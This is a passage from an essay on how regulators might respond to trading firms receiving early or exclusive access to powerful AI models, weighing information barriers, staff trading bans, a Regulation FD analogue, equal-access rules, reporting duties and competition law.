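Without a new rule, regulators could still punish fraud, market manipulation and the misuse of confidential information. They could not act against a fund merely for having a better model, and they usually wouldn't know that it had one.

One reason to accept this is that better analysis makes prices more accurate, and firms will pay for that analysis only if they can profit from it. If a fund spent $10 million on an AI system and then had to share it with every competitor, it probably wouldn't build another.

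This argument is strong for a model that a firm builds itself and weaker for one that a developer lends to the firm for a few weeks. If the public gets the same model nine weeks later, a rule against trading with it early would delay the improvement in prices by about nine weeks. The firm also did little to create the model, unless its fees or testing helped develop it.

Regulators would also struggle to decide which model is stronger. The ranking of the leading models changes from one test to another, and scores on general tests have predicted trading results poorly. A rule could require that firms have equal access to a named version of a model, but it could hardly make them equally capable, because they may differ in how often they query the model and in the software they use with it.

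Past trading reforms had unintended effects. *The Regulation of Trading Markets*, by Mahoney and Rauterberg, describes how Congress hoped that automation would let investors trade directly with one another. Instead, high-speed traders replaced many of the old intermediaries. Private investors still got faster trades and lower costs than ever before, so unequal speed did not stop them from benefiting.

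### Limits on how firms use a restricted model

Anthropic already restricted its partners' use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity. A stricter programme would add an information barrier like the one banks keep between merger advisers and traders. The bank's security team would have accounts for the model but its traders would not, and the bank would log every use. If the team found a serious flaw in a listed company's software, the bank would stop its traders from dealing in that company's shares until the flaw became public.

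US brokers and investment advisers must already guard against misuse of material nonpublic information, which could include knowledge of such a flaw, but they are not required to keep traders away from a better model. Developers can require that by contract, and officials can ask for it. When Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell urged banks to use Mythos Preview, they could have asked the banks to promise that their trading desks would not use it.

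Developers that keep customers' prompts, as Anthropic does, could detect many breaches of limits on use. Suppose partners run 10,000 sessions a month on a restricted model, and 20 of them are for trading. A filter that catches 90% of the trading sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 18 trading sessions and about 200 others. A few people could check them all. A public model with 10 million sessions a month would produce almost 218,000 flags at the same rates. Limits on use are therefore easier to enforce in a small programme.

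A barrier between a firm's security staff and its traders cannot stop all knowledge from passing between them. Security staff who work out how to get the best results from a restricted model could teach the traders before the public version comes out.

### Trading bans for AI companies and their staff

An AI company could ban employees from trading individual shares or betting on AI events, but let them own broad index funds. This would be easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule against using confidential information for personal gain, because nobody would need to prove what an employee knew.

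Employers can generally impose such a ban by contract. To monitor it, they could follow the SEC's rules for investment advisers, which require staff with access to sensitive information to report their holdings every year and their trades every quarter. An employee could still hide a trade by using a relative's account or an anonymous account on a prediction market. The ban would also stop honest employees from protecting themselves against a fall in AI shares, which may make up most of their wealth.

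Banning the company itself from trading would probably require a new law. In 2010 Congress barred US banks from most trading for their own profit, with exceptions for purposes such as hedging. Regulators took more than three years to finish the main regulation, the Volcker rule, partly because a hedge can look just like a speculative trade. AI companies also need to invest their cash and hedge against changes in exchange rates.

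A ban would also have to define an AI company. Jane Street trains its own models, so a ban on trading by every model developer would force it to stop either training models or trading. Lawmakers could limit the ban to companies that sell general-purpose models to others. To cover High-Flyer, they would also have to include firms under the same control as an AI developer. US or EU authorities would have trouble enforcing the ban against a Chinese fund, except perhaps for trades in their own markets.

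### Simultaneous release and Regulation FD

The closest US precedent for making a company inform everyone at once is Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. If a listed US company deliberately gives material nonpublic information about itself to people such as analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish promptly, usually within a day. It may share the information privately with people who agree to keep it confidential.

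Regulation FD would not stop an AI developer from selling a stronger model to only one fund. The rule covers what a listed company reveals about itself or its own securities. If a fund uses the model to infer from published accounts that a bank will have to write off a loan, the information is about the bank, and the bank has revealed nothing new. The developer may not know what the fund learned from the model.

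The rule could also apply when a listed AI developer tells a trading firm that its next model is much better than investors expect. If this information is material to the developer's own share price, the developer must disclose it publicly unless the trading firm has promised to keep it confidential. A normal agreement to test an unreleased model would probably include that promise.

An AI equivalent of Regulation FD could cover either the model's answers or the model itself. If developers had to publish the answers, competitors could copy each fund's research for free and see which companies it was studying. A rule on models would have to specify which models it covers and whether giving one to a firm for testing counts as a release. The SEC adopted Regulation FD mainly under its power over listed companies' reporting. That power does not extend to software releases, so Congress would almost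 certainly have to pass a new law.

Anyone can check a public release date, but regulators would need a developer's account records to find private tests. Complying with an equal-access rule would also be expensive, because an AI developer needs more computing power for every new customer. By comparison, a company can satisfy Regulation FD with a press release, and the distributor of the Michigan consumer survey could send one number to all its clients at once. An AI developer might respond to the rule by delaying the release for everyone or by ending early tests with trading firms such as IMC.

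Even then, firms with more computing power or better staff would keep an advantage, and the developer's own employees would still have used the model first.

### Equal terms, as for exchanges

Co-location lets high-speed traders pay to keep their computers beside a stock exchange's. US exchanges must not discriminate unfairly between co-location customers, and must file the service's terms and fees with the SEC. EU rules require that customers who pay for the same service get the same conditions, including the length of the cables.

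A similar rule for AI would apply when a developer offers a restricted model to financial firms. The developer would publish its conditions, such as security standards, and accept every firm that met them, at the same price and from the same date. This would deal with favouritism without requiring a public release. Anthropic's programmes for Mythos 5.2 already have some of these features, including vetting and a standard price.

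Exchanges have these duties because they are licensed markets, and securities regulators have no comparable power over AI developers. Registering developers as investment advisers, a possibility Foster and Sherman raised, would not be enough. US advisers owe duties to each client, but they can generally offer clients different levels of service if they disclose it.

Regulators can detect breaches of the exchange rules from precise records. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange agreed to pay a $5 million penalty after the SEC found that it had sent market data to some paying customers before sending it to the public feed. The gaps ranged from a few milliseconds to several seconds. A developer's records would easily show that one fund had received a model three weeks before another. It would be harder to tell whether both funds received equally good service, because one might get faster answers,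 higher usage limits or help from the developer's engineers.

Rationing access would also be difficult. If 500 firms qualified but the developer had enough computing power for only 100, it would have to use a queue or a lottery, or give each firm a small allowance. Smaller investors might still be unable to afford access, just as many cannot afford co-location.

### Telling regulators about early access

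Regulators could instead require trading firms to report any model they can use before the public can. Each report would need to state the version, the date access began, the permitted uses and whether traders could use the model. Large US hedge fund managers already file confidential reports with the SEC, which could propose adding these questions. EU regulators can already ask firms for details of their algorithmic trading strategies. Requiring routine reports from AI developers would probably take a new law, but it would let regulators check whether firms had left anything out.

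Reports of this kind could help fill the largest gap in the evidence. Regulators have access to detailed trading records, so they could compare firms' results before and after the firms received a stronger model. Over a nine-week lead, or about 45 trading days, one firm's annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.4, which would hide almost any plausible improvement. Averaging the results of 50 firms would reduce the error to about 0.33 if their results were independent. If regulators also knew the firms' normal performance well, they could detect an average improvement of roughly 0.7.

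Publishing the reports would let market makers and other investors know when to expect better-informed traders, but hackers would also learn which firms had a powerful model worth stealing access to. Keeping the reports confidential would avoid this, and regulators could still publish overall results.

### Competition law

Competition law could help if a developer used a long-lasting lead to exclude some firms, but US companies are generally free to choose their customers. In a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist rarely has to deal with its competitors. A fund that only buys AI models isn't even a competitor of the developer.

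EU law is stricter. It bars a dominant company from offering similar customers different terms if this puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. An excluded fund would first have to show that the developer was dominant, which would be hard while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models of similar strength. The developer could also argue that it had good safety reasons for refusing access.

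Authorities might have a better case against a contract in which a fund paid a developer not to supply the fund's competitors. They would still have to show that the contract seriously harmed competition, and if it was secret, there might be no one to complain. A case could also take years, while the known leads of restricted models over public ones have lasted weeks or months.

### When a model is too dangerous to share

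Giving Mythos Preview, with its hacking skills, to every financial firm would have made access fairer but misuse more likely. If each firm had a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone use the model for an attack, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such incident in a year would be about 5% with 50 firms and over 99% with 5,000.

Wide restrictions may also reduce safety, because firms without the model may be slower to fix their own software. In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Seers says that UK banks still could not use Mythos in mid-July. Nagel's argument for wider access is strongest when applied to bank security, since a successful attack on one bank can spread to others. It supports giving the model to security teams at more banks, but not to their traders.

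Regulators can make access fairer for trading by limiting what the favoured firms do with the model, rather than by giving it to more firms. If no partner may use a restricted model for investment until the public has an equivalent, other investors lose no money to firms that have it, and no additional firm can misuse it. Share prices would reflect the model's insights later, but that seems a small loss when the lead is nine weeks.

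A developer could also use safety as an excuse, calling a model dangerous and then selling exclusive access to the fund that pays most. Regulators could ask whether the developer's choice of customers fits the stated danger. A developer that withholds a model from the public because of its hacking skills might reasonably give access to companies that maintain critical software, but it is hard to see why it should give access to one hedge fund's stock pickers and not another's.

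Developers can avoid much of the conflict by blocking dangerous uses of a model instead of withholding the whole model. Anthropic now takes this approach with Fable, although the June suspension showed that such safeguards can fail.

A ban on early trading would work less well for a model that never became safe enough to release, because the ban could last indefinitely and prevent prices from reflecting the model's useful analysis. The developer might then sell a narrower service that analyzed company accounts but refused all other requests. This service would be much less dangerous, so regulators could more easily require the developer to offer it to all investors on equal terms.
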